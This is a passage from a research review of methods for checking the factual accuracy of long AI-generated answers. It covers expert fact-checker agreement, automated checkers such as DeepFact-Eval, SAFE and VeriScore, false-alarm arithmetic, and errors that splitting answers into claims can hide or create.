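Wilde and colleagues also recorded the experts' reasoning and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same official statements and still disagree about whether they show that "most" states hold this view.

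The experts agreed much more when they classified the type of source an answer cited (0.83) or judged whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than when they checked facts. The neutrality raters followed a flowchart with named rules and examples, which may explain their higher agreement. For source types, refining the guidelines had raised agreement from 0.74 to 0.82. More detailed rules for borderline claims might therefore help fact-checkers agree too, although the checkers could then all make the same mistakes.

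How a study treats ambiguous claims also affects how many errors it finds. NewsBench's experts gave such claims the benefit of the doubt and marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. DeepFact counted inconclusive claims as unsupported. One of its reports called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to a kind of project scheduling. The specialist found no reviews that established this and marked the claim inconclusive. It would probably have passed as true under NewsBench's rule, so the two studies' error rates are not comparable.

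Senior experts settled the disagreements in NewsBench. In a separate review, a senior fact-checker examined more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true but an automated checker had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the automated checker was right or the claim was ambiguous, though this figure covers only disputed claims. Here too, experts had accepted a claim that was nearly right, that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some were still in force.

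### The missing comparison with holistic rating

No study appears to have had the same experts rate increasingly difficult answers both holistically and claim by claim. ExpertQA's experts rated whole answers for usefulness, not accuracy. They rated 87% to 89% of the answers GPT-4 wrote on its own as useful. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers chose between whole answers to scientific questions. The quality checks measured whether they agreed with each other and with their own earlier votes, but not whether the answers they preferred were more accurate.

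The closest match concerns reviews of scientific papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 single criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. After judging the criticisms of a paper, the scientists said which AI reviews were at least as good overall as the best human one:

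| AI reviewer | Criticisms that passed | Papers on which its whole review matched or beat the best human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 30.3% |

Both methods ranked the three models in the same order, but they differed on how the models compared with people. GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead on individual criticisms, since only 48.2% of the best human reviewers' criticisms passed. Yet the scientists considered its review as a whole worse than the best human one on just over half of the papers. One possible reason is that AI reviews were limited to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, and a scientist judging the whole review could take into account what it left out.

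The scientists gave their whole-review verdicts just after judging every criticism, so the verdicts were not independent of those judgments. The scientists also disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. On 908 criticisms that two scientists judged, they agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares specific questions with broader ratings. Experts assessed papers on whether microbes cause cancer. They disagreed completely on 7.7% of the multiple-choice questions about specific features and on 19.8% of the graded judgments, such as a paper's overall reliability. This fits the idea that narrow questions are easier to agree on, but the two kinds of question also used different answer scales, and the study had no planted errors to show which experts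 were right.

In an older experiment, the medical journal *BMJ* sent its peer reviewers three whole papers, each with nine major errors inserted. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers were asked to take part. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. That is about 29% to 33%, compared with at least 53% for DeepFact's specialists checking single sentences. The gap is consistent with claim checking helping, but the reviewers were assessing clinical trials, and the planted errors may have been harder to find.

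## Automated checkers on expert-level text

Huang and colleagues also tested programs on the claims their specialists had checked. Their test set, DeepFact-Bench, contains 621 claims from deep research reports, including the 143 hidden claims with known answers. Its answer key is mostly the specialists' verdicts after three rounds of auditing.

They ran four checkers designed for simple facts: SAFE, VeriScore, Factcheck-GPT and FIRE. They also ran two general research agents, GPT-Researcher and SmolAgents, which search the web and reason about what they find, and their own checker, DeepFact-Eval. The table gives results for all seven with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 as well.

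| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 77% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 49% | 61% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | 59% |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | – | – |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 80% |

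The estimates in the last column assume that about 61% of the claims are supported, as the published figures for most of the checkers imply. A program that approved every claim would be right about 61% of the time, more often than any of the four older checkers. SmolAgents' last two cells are blank because its published precision and recall don't fit its accuracy.

SAFE caught about as many unsupported claims as the best version of DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected 59% of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, approved nearly every claim. Huang and colleagues explain that general research agents tend to accept a source as evidence when it is merely on the same topic.

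The scoring rule put the older checkers at a disadvantage because they split each sentence into atomic claims, and the researchers counted the sentence as unsupported if the checker rejected any one of them. If a sentence contains four claims and a checker wrongly rejects 20% of true claims, independently of each other, it will reject 59% of fully supported sentences (1 − 0.8^4). SAFE may therefore misjudge single claims much less often than the table suggests.

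### Why search snippets fall short

SAFE and VeriScore judge claims from search snippets, the short extracts shown under each result. This often works for a date of birth, but sources rarely state a technical claim in a single sentence. For example, one report included the claim that word-matching scores, common for grading short answers, become less useful as answers get longer. DeepFact-Eval confirmed this by combining papers that use such scores on short answers with others showing that the scores match human judgments poorly on long ones. A checker that finds only one of these two groups of papers will probably mark the claim unsupported.

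Search snippets often contain too little information to verify even everyday claims. In *Give Me More Details* (2023), fifteen people examined real-world claims and their search results. They found enough information to verify the claim in 46% of the snippets, and in 82% of cases when they had the source documents, but the gap was smaller when they had to give verdicts. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) describes an automated checker that did nearly as well on real-world claims with snippets alone as with longer extracts.

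Automated checkers have more trouble with scientific claims. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that failures on one set of climate claims were concentrated among claims that no single Wikipedia passage could settle. Another set contained scientific findings restated in the informal language of social media. The checkers often answered that there was not enough information, because the posts shared little wording with the papers.

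Full documents don't solve the problem by themselves. *ElementCheck* includes an experiment with a checker based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on mostly non-specialist text:

| Evidence | Supported sentences approved | Other sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten snippets | 94.5% | 16.1% |
| Passages from five full web pages | 93.3% | 8.9% |
| Ten snippets, then a second search on unclear parts | 88.9% | 52.0% |
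| Passages from five full web pages, then a second search | 89.7% | 41.4% |

The extra text made this checker slightly worse, perhaps because much of it was irrelevant. A second search worked far better, because the checker first rewrote the unclear part of the sentence as a new claim. This checker was also biased towards approving claims, unlike the older checkers on DeepFact-Bench, so weak evidence doesn't lead every model to answer "unsupported".

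The same paper compares older checkers on general and scientific text using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences approved and the share of other sentences flagged. Guessing scores 50%. With GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore scored 68% to 70% on five general collections and 60% to 62% on two scientific ones. It also returned verdicts on fewer of the scientific sentences. SAFE did poorly on both kinds of text, scoring 53% to 59% on the general collections and about 52% on the scientific ones.

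### How DeepFact-Eval searches

DeepFact-Eval checks a sentence from a report in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence refers to.
2. It writes up to five search queries that cover different parts of the topic.
3. It retrieves documents through Google and has a smaller model summarize each one.
4. It puts follow-up questions to each document about details that the claim depends on and the summary may have left out.
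5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it returns to step 2 for one more round before giving a verdict and its reasons.

The fourth step matters most for near-misses, such as the planted error that changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A summary of the source might say only that such genes are common in farm soil, which seems to fit both figures. Asking how many genes the study found per cell would reveal the difference.

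The search method seems to matter more than the amount of searching or the choice of model. Giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval still reached 72.5% with Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, and no other program did as well with GPT-4.1.

A faster version of DeepFact-Eval checks related claims together. When it checks claims in groups of ten, accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%. Nearly all of the loss comes from missed errors. The share of unsupported claims it catches drops from about 77% to 57%, while false alarms stay at about 11%.

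Even the full version of DeepFact-Eval misses some errors. One report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts. The checker found a paper that described another group's work that way, and approved the claim. The specialist looked up that group's work and found that the group had trained no such model. In another case, the checker confirmed that a study had used three named question sets, but missed that the report wrongly described one of them as requiring several steps of reasoning.

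### A checker that helped write its answer key

DeepFact-Eval had an unfair advantage on DeepFact-Bench. In the second and third audits, the specialists revised the answer key after reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons, and every change they accepted moved the key closer to those verdicts. They had 247 claims to review in the second audit and 182 in the third. DeepFact-Eval leads GPT-Researcher by only about 89 claims, so the accepted changes could in principle explain the whole lead.

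The hidden claims partly address this objection, because their correct answers were fixed in advance and no other program did better on them than DeepFact-Eval. However, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contain planted errors, so they mainly test whether a checker catches mistakes. DeepFact-Eval's big advantage over SAFE and VeriScore is that it rejects fewer supported claims, and only the 23 hidden claims without planted errors can test that.

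Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on samples from three older collections whose labels it had not influenced. It matched the label on 84.6% of 188 claims from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts, and on 82% of 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, a collection of chatbot claims. It matched only 55% of the 200 sentences from ExpertQA, but the blind recheck of ExpertQA showed that many of its labels were probably wrong.

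Bad labels explain some of the mismatches on SciFact too. One claim, labeled true, was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it mentioned a rare variant that appeared to raise the risk. DeepFact-Eval marked the claim false, and the expert who rechecked it agreed.

After such rechecks, Huang and colleagues estimate the checker's true accuracy at 94.7% on SciFact and 93% on Factcheck-Bench. These estimates are probably too high, because the researchers rechecked only claims where the checker and the dataset's label disagreed. Rechecking could therefore raise the score but never lower it, even if the checker and the label were sometimes both wrong. For 17 disputed SciFact claims, experts also compared the checker's explanation with the dataset's without knowing which was which. They preferred the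 checker's for four claims and the dataset's for six, and could not decide on the other seven.

The older collections show that DeepFact-Eval can work on labels it was not used to produce. The researchers did not run the other checkers on the same samples, so these results can't show whether it is better than them. It is probably better than snippet-based checkers on technical reports, but how much better is uncertain.

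### False alarms when most claims are true

Suppose a checker catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If an answer makes 100 claims and 60 are true (roughly ChatGPT's accuracy on biographies in 2023), the checker flags 28 of the 40 false claims and 3 of the 60 true ones. So 28 of its 31 flags, or about 90%, are correct.

If 95 of the 100 claims are true, the same checker flags on average 3.5 of the 5 false claims and 4.75 of the 95 true ones. Now only 42% of its flags are correct, although the checker itself hasn't changed. In general, if *p* is the factual precision of the text, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of true claims wrongly flagged:

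share of flags that are correct = d(1 − p) / (d(1 − p) + fp)

| Real factual precision | Errors caught per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Flags that are correct | Precision the checker would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 280 | 30 | 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 140 | 40 | 78% | 82% |
| 95% | 35 | 47.5 | 42% | 92% |
| 99% | 7 | 49.5 | 12% | 94% |

The last column shows that the checker scores weak models too high and strong models too low. A model that improves from 95% to 99% accuracy makes 80% fewer errors, but its reported score rises by less than 3 points. A model with no errors would score 95%.

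For accurate models, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. When 95% of a model's claims are true, only 51% of the checker's flags would be correct even if it caught every false claim. If it kept its 70% detection rate but wrongly flagged only 1% of true claims, 79% of its flags would be correct.

DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, the best checker on DeepFact-Bench, wrongly flagged 8% of supported claims and correctly flagged about 80% of the others. At those rates, if 95% of a report's claims were supported, only about a third of the checker's flags would be correct.

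Very low published error rates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's checker found errors in 1.0% of the claims in biographies that GPT-5 wrote with web access. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of true claims would report the same rate for a model that made no mistakes.

### A real case from cardiology

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited every flag an automated checker raised. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers repeated this three times with four search settings.

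The checker flagged 606 claims and accepted 14,274, counting repeats. Only 284 of the flagged claims (47%) were really wrong. The checker misjudged another 235 that agreed with the guideline. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, and the researchers estimated from this that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 95% of all the claims were correct and that the checker flagged only about 2% of those, though they still made up most of its flags. The figures also imply that it caught about 39% of the errors, with a range of 23% to 75% because of the uncertainty in the doctor's sample.

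The errors it missed were small. For example, the checker accepted a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

The system rewrote every claim the checker flagged, so false alarms led it to turn some correct claims into errors. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

The researchers had GPT-5.4, a stronger model, judge the 606 flagged claims again using the same passages, which helped somewhat. It upheld the flags on 234 of the 284 real errors, but also on 149 of the other 322 claims. Keeping only the flags that both models supported would raise the share of real errors from 47% to 61%. GPT-5.4 was more useful for finding errors the first model had missed. Of the claims the first model had accepted, three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 that it did not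 dispute.

Flags are more often correct where errors are common, as expected from the arithmetic. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested a checker on medical replies that a language model had edited to sound more empathetic. The checker flagged 262 of 1,230 facts as additions to the original reply, and reviewers confirmed 219 of these (84%), so at least 18% of all the facts were additions. In Cecil and Freedman's study, nearly a third of the sections contained an error, and 90% of GPT-5's flags were correct.

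Weak evidence can also lead a checker to reject many true claims in ordinary text. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) labeled 300 claims from biographies and other general answers without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the scores of models that wrote long answers fell by about 20 points. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

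Comparing a checker's flags on faulty and original answers is a simple way to reveal false alarms. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted clinical errors in medical answers. Checks against retrieved sources caught some errors that standard scoring lists had missed, but they also flagged the original answers. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, found a similar trade-off in summaries of long documents. Advanced checkers caught more errors in older models' summaries but were prone to false alarms.

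### Checking citations in specialist fields

Checking is easier when the answer supplies the evidence, because the checker only has to decide whether the cited text supports the claim. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts judged 200 pairs of a clinical claim and its reference. GPT-4.1 agreed well with the experts' majority verdict (kappa 0.79). The older checkers did much worse on DeepFact-Bench when they also used GPT-4.1, although the tasks and texts differ.

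*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of checking on answers for veterinarians. Six language models answered 67 questions based on real queries, quoting excerpts from research papers. Veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners judged whether the excerpts supported each of 4,986 claims, with three people per claim. Their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62).

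Agreement with the human verdicts depended heavily on which model was the judge. The verdicts of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash correlated with the human ones at 0.78, and those of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, at 0.72. Two other small models reached only 0.45 and 0.40. The weakest judges approved too many claims.

VetScore also drops the assumption that all claims matter equally. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. If *h* is that rating:

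score = 1 − (sum of h^2.426 over unsupported claims) / (sum of h^2.426 over all claims)

The exponent makes a claim rated 5 count about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. Suppose an answer makes three trivial claims, which its sources support, and one dangerous claim about a drug dose, which they don't. Its factual precision is 75%, but its VetScore is 6%.

The weights did not bring these scores closer to the experts' judgments. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the full method correlated at 0.76 with scores calculated from the experts' ratings of support and harm, and leaving out the harm ratings gave 0.77. Weighting helped when the researchers measured the total amount of unsupported harm in a passage instead of its share, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.67 without weights.

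Asking the same model for one harm-weighted score, without splitting the passage into claims, reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.46. This comparison favors claim checking because the human scores also came from ratings of single claims. The experts never scored a passage as a whole.

VetScore tests whether a claim matches its quoted evidence, not whether the claim is true, so an invented quotation could make a false claim look supported. Kartáč and colleagues separately compared the quotations with the papers and found that Mistral Small 4 had fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep research reports, avoids some of these problems by giving the checker passages from the source itself. It also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the evidence together does.

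When the supplied evidence isn't enough, a checker can search for more. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a system that splits biomedical sentences into atomic claims and searches the web only when a verdict is uncertain. On 300 test items, the system reached an F1 of 66.7%, compared with 60.7% when the same small model checked whole sentences. The experiment changed both the splitting and the search, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

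Confirming that a checker's flags are correct is hard even for a professional. *One note in three* (2026) audited AI systems that write medical notes from recorded consultations. An automated panel screened the suspected errors, and a physician reviewed 30 of them in one session, upholding 20 of the 21 that the panel had passed and all nine that it had rejected. The high approval rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to agree with any flag.

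## Errors that splitting an answer hides or creates

A checker can judge every claim correctly and still be wrong about the answer as a whole. Splitting an answer removes the connections between its claims, and some errors exist only in those connections:

| Problem | Answer | What the checker approves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize. Soon afterwards, Pierre Curie died in a street accident. | Her second prize, his accident |
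| Two people merged | Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. | The birth of one Dick Hanley, the death of another |
| Lost qualifier | Marie Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband. | Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry |
| Omission | Ibuprofen relieves pain and lowers a fever. (The user has mentioned a stomach ulcer.) | Both effects of ibuprofen |
| Broken argument | Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. | Tokyo's population, Mount Fuji's rank |

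Pierre Curie died in 1906, five years before Marie won her second Nobel Prize, which she did not share. Ibuprofen can make a stomach ulcer bleed. The Hanley and Fuji examples come from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024). Even when a checker finds an error, a score that counts all claims equally gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong publication year.

A careful splitter could avoid some of these problems by also extracting the connection between claims, such as "Pierre Curie died after Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize". Several studies have tested how well real checkers handle these problems.

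### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary in chronological order. The researchers shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she goes out with John. In the false version, Amy goes out with John first, which seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

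Two people checked 200 of the false summaries. Nearly all kept the original events intact and changed the meaning of the story.

Each evaluator then scored how well the true and false summaries matched the original script or book. Zheng and colleagues report the results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. For example, if two true summaries score 0.9 and 0.7 and two false ones score 0.8 and 0.6, the true summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. A perfect evaluator gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%.

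| Evaluator | Average AUC | 80–90% of event pairs reversed | 5–15% of event pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini rating the whole summary | 64.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did about 14 points better when it rated whole summaries, which suggests that splitting removed useful information. But holistic rating was also poor, even on stories that ran almost entirely backwards. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and larger models may do much better. Among the Qwen 3 models tested, the average AUC for holistic rating rose from 51% for the smallest to 63% for the largest.

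DoveScore is the researchers' own repair. It separates events from lasting facts, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and checks both kinds against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = a × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − a) × (share of lasting facts supported)

Here *a* is the share of claims that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a summary contains eight events and two lasting facts, all supported, but puts half of the event pairs in the wrong order. Its FActScore is 100%, while its DoveScore is 60% (0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1).

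In the test, DoveScore was only about a point better than the same model rating whole summaries. GPT-4o-mini probably often misjudged the order of events, since a reliable order check should easily recognize a story in which more than 80% of event pairs are reversed.

### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people with Wikipedia pages. They gave language models five Wikipedia passages for each name, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Meta's open model Llama 2 gave a swimmer named Dick Hanley the death date of another Dick Hanley, known for American football. The biography still had a FActScore of 100%, because each claim had support somewhere in Wikipedia.

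The automatic version of FActScore can avoid this mistake by consulting only one person's page, but someone must first decide which person the answer is about. A checker that searches the web separately for each claim is more likely to make this mistake.

Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It finds the Wikipedia page that fits each group best and checks the whole group against that page. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models:

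| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 (13B) | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama often copied sentences from the passages, so its individual claims were usually correct, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

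An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but was too lenient, giving Llama 86.4%, 8 points above the human result. Since the researchers chose ambiguous names and the models are old, these figures can't show how often current chatbots merge people.

### Lost qualifiers

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". RefChecker, an older tool that reduces text to subject, relation and object, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as one claim and lists the year and the exclusion separately. A checker that finds a total including the overseas departments would reject the population claim, even though the original sentence is correct. VeriScore avoids this error by keeping everything in one claim, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

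The TriQua system keeps the population as the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker sees all three together but can mark each separately. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two out of three instead of zero.

This made little difference on 157 ChatGPT biographies. With the researchers' main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore.

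TriQua had a clearer advantage on GPT-4's answers about more varied and abstract topics. Two language models judged whether each extracted claim preserved the meaning of the original text. They accepted at least 98% of TriQua's claims, 96% to 97% of VeriScore's and 91% to 93% of RefChecker's. There was no human answer key to check these judgments against.

The same test shows a risk of decontextualisation, the usual way to fix claims that are unclear on their own. VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand without the surrounding text, but the researchers read some of them and found that VeriScore sometimes added details that weren't in the source. A checker may then reject a claim that the answer never made.

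### Omissions and broken arguments

Claims taken from an answer can't include what the answer left out. A coverage score can reveal an omission only if someone has listed what the answer should contain. A holistic rater can mark the ibuprofen answer down for the missing warning, although people and language models often fail to notice omissions.

A broken argument is easier to catch if it leads to a false conclusion, because the checker can reject the conclusion itself. If the conclusion is true, as in the Mount Fuji example, the only error is the word "because". Chiang and Lee point out that D-FActScore doesn't detect this kind of error and leave the problem to future work.

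A possible fix is to look for connections before splitting. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), a small model first identifies any relations the sentence depends on, such as cause, time or comparison, and is then instructed to preserve them in the claims. This improved verdicts overall on ordinary chatbot answers, but the researchers did not test it on arguments with a deliberately false link.

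### How the splitter changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. The score for this one sentence can be anything from 0% to 100%:

| Claims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
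|---|---|---|
| He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| He was French. He was a mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a mathematician. (The splitter leaves out the rest.) | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same biographies, generated by 12 language models. The average FActScore varied with the splitter. The average number of extracted claims that were faithful to the text also varied, from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography.

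Some splitting methods produce claims that the original text doesn't make. One method, based on grammatical analysis, turned "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and the original text supported only 86% of the claims the method produced. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Doing so raised the FActScore in most of their comparisons, because Wikipedia usually didn't support those claims either.

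Even a faithful splitter can raise the score by dividing true statements more finely. Suppose an answer makes eight true statements and two false ones, so its precision is 80%. If the splitter divides each true statement into two claims and leaves the false ones whole, 16 of 18 claims are true and precision rises to 89%. With three claims per true statement, it is 24 out of 26, or 92%. In general, with *S* true statements, *U* false ones and *k* claims per true statement:

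precision = kS / (kS + U)

Finer splitting can also lower an answer's score without adding any errors. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%. If the splitter divides each false claim into two false claims, only 8 of 12 claims are true, and the score falls to 67%. In Wanner and colleagues' experiment, the splitter that produced the most claims gave a lower FActScore than most of the others.

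Checking whole sentences instead of claims can lower the score a lot. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), an automated checker supported 72% of the claims in biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 46% of the sentences. (The claim figure leaves out opinions.)

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, also warns that a language model may change a false statement into a true one while splitting an answer. Suppose an answer says that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910, and the splitter writes 1911, the correct year. The checker will approve the claim, and the error won't lower the answer's score.

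Huang proposes measuring three qualities of a split: whether the claims together cover the original, whether each is faithful to it, and whether they avoid repeating each other. The third quality matters because Wanner and colleagues rated splitters by their number of faithful claims, so a splitter could do well by paraphrasing the same claim many times. Huang's measure groups claims that overlap in meaning. If *P* is the share of the claims that fall in a group, then:

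diversity = −(sum of P × log P over all groups)

Four paraphrases of one claim form a single group and score 0, while four distinct claims score about 1.39 and eight score about 2.08. Finer splitting therefore still raises the score, so the measure can't be used to decide how large a claim should be.

The model behind these measures was right on 99% of test examples made in the same way as its training data. It was right on only 83% and 72% of examples in two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, so the measures may be less reliable on other kinds of text.

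### Why splits still pass audits

Bouchard and colleagues also audited their splitter by hand. Two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one of the claims were faithful to the answer, and the model had missed only three claims. Thirteen of the faithful claims were hard to understand without the surrounding text.

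Kartáč and colleagues checked how their VetScore system had split 120 short passages from answers for veterinarians, and found problems in 11 (9%). In five the meaning had shifted slightly, in three the splitting was incomplete, in two a reference such as a pronoun was unclear, and one contained uninformative claims. When the researchers corrected the splits and reran the rest of the system, the scores of the 11 passages changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or only 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

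Both teams audited their own splitters on small samples, but the results suggest that language models usually extract individual claims well. This is compatible with the poor results on MontageLie and merged biographies, because the audits tested only whether each claim was faithful to the answer and whether any claims were missing. The Dick Hanley biography would pass, since it does say that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A MontageLie summary would pass too, unless the auditor counted the order of events as a missing claim. Most of the veterinary passages were about a sentence long, so that audit had little chance of revealing lost connections between sentences.

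The audits also sampled more ordinary answers, whereas MontageLie and the ambiguous names were chosen so that connections between facts would matter. An account of how a patient's illness developed has many more connections to get wrong than a list of facts about a chemical element. None of these studies measured how often ordinary answers contain errors in these connections.

An audit that finds no errors in a split also doesn't settle what the score should be. The splits of the Babbage sentence that score 0% and 50% are both faithful and complete.

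### How large a claim should be

Larger units preserve more context, and sometimes it is best not to split at all. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether it helps to split statements into two to four claims before checking them against a document, rather than checking them whole. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialized checkers.

The TriQua study found much the same with newer models. When the researchers supplied the evidence, checking short statements whole gave an F1 of 86.2%. Splitting them first gave 85.9% with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with RefChecker. As on DeepFact-Bench, a statement failed if the checker rejected any part of it. Liu and colleagues say this agrees with Hu, Long and Wang's earlier finding that splitting can hurt the checking of short claims when the checker is strong. Hu and colleagues traced the harm to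 four kinds of splitting error, namely lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changed meaning.

These tests leave out what may be the main advantage of small claims, that a checker can search for evidence on each one. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved verdicts only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole statement's evidence for each claim did not improve verdicts on two of the collections tested.

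The best size also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes DyDecomp, a system that learns how far to split for a particular checker, and reports that it raised accuracy by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. DyDecomp did less well when Magomere and colleagues compared it with their own splitter, DAD, and two older ones in six settings:

| Splitter | Average number of claims | Average F1 |
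|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| DAD | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |

The two splitters that produced a moderate number of claims did best. However, DyDecomp used different models from the others for splitting and checking, so its result isn't directly comparable. DAD beat VeriScore with almost the same number of claims, which suggests that the quality of claims matters as well as their size.

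Checking larger units doesn't catch every error. AlignScore checks whole sentences, but it still did little better than guessing on MontageLie because the false order spanned multiple sentences.

### Weighting claims by harm

VetScore gives more weight to potentially harmful claims. Kartáč and colleagues chose the weights so that claims with the top harm rating would carry half the total weight if all five ratings were equally common.

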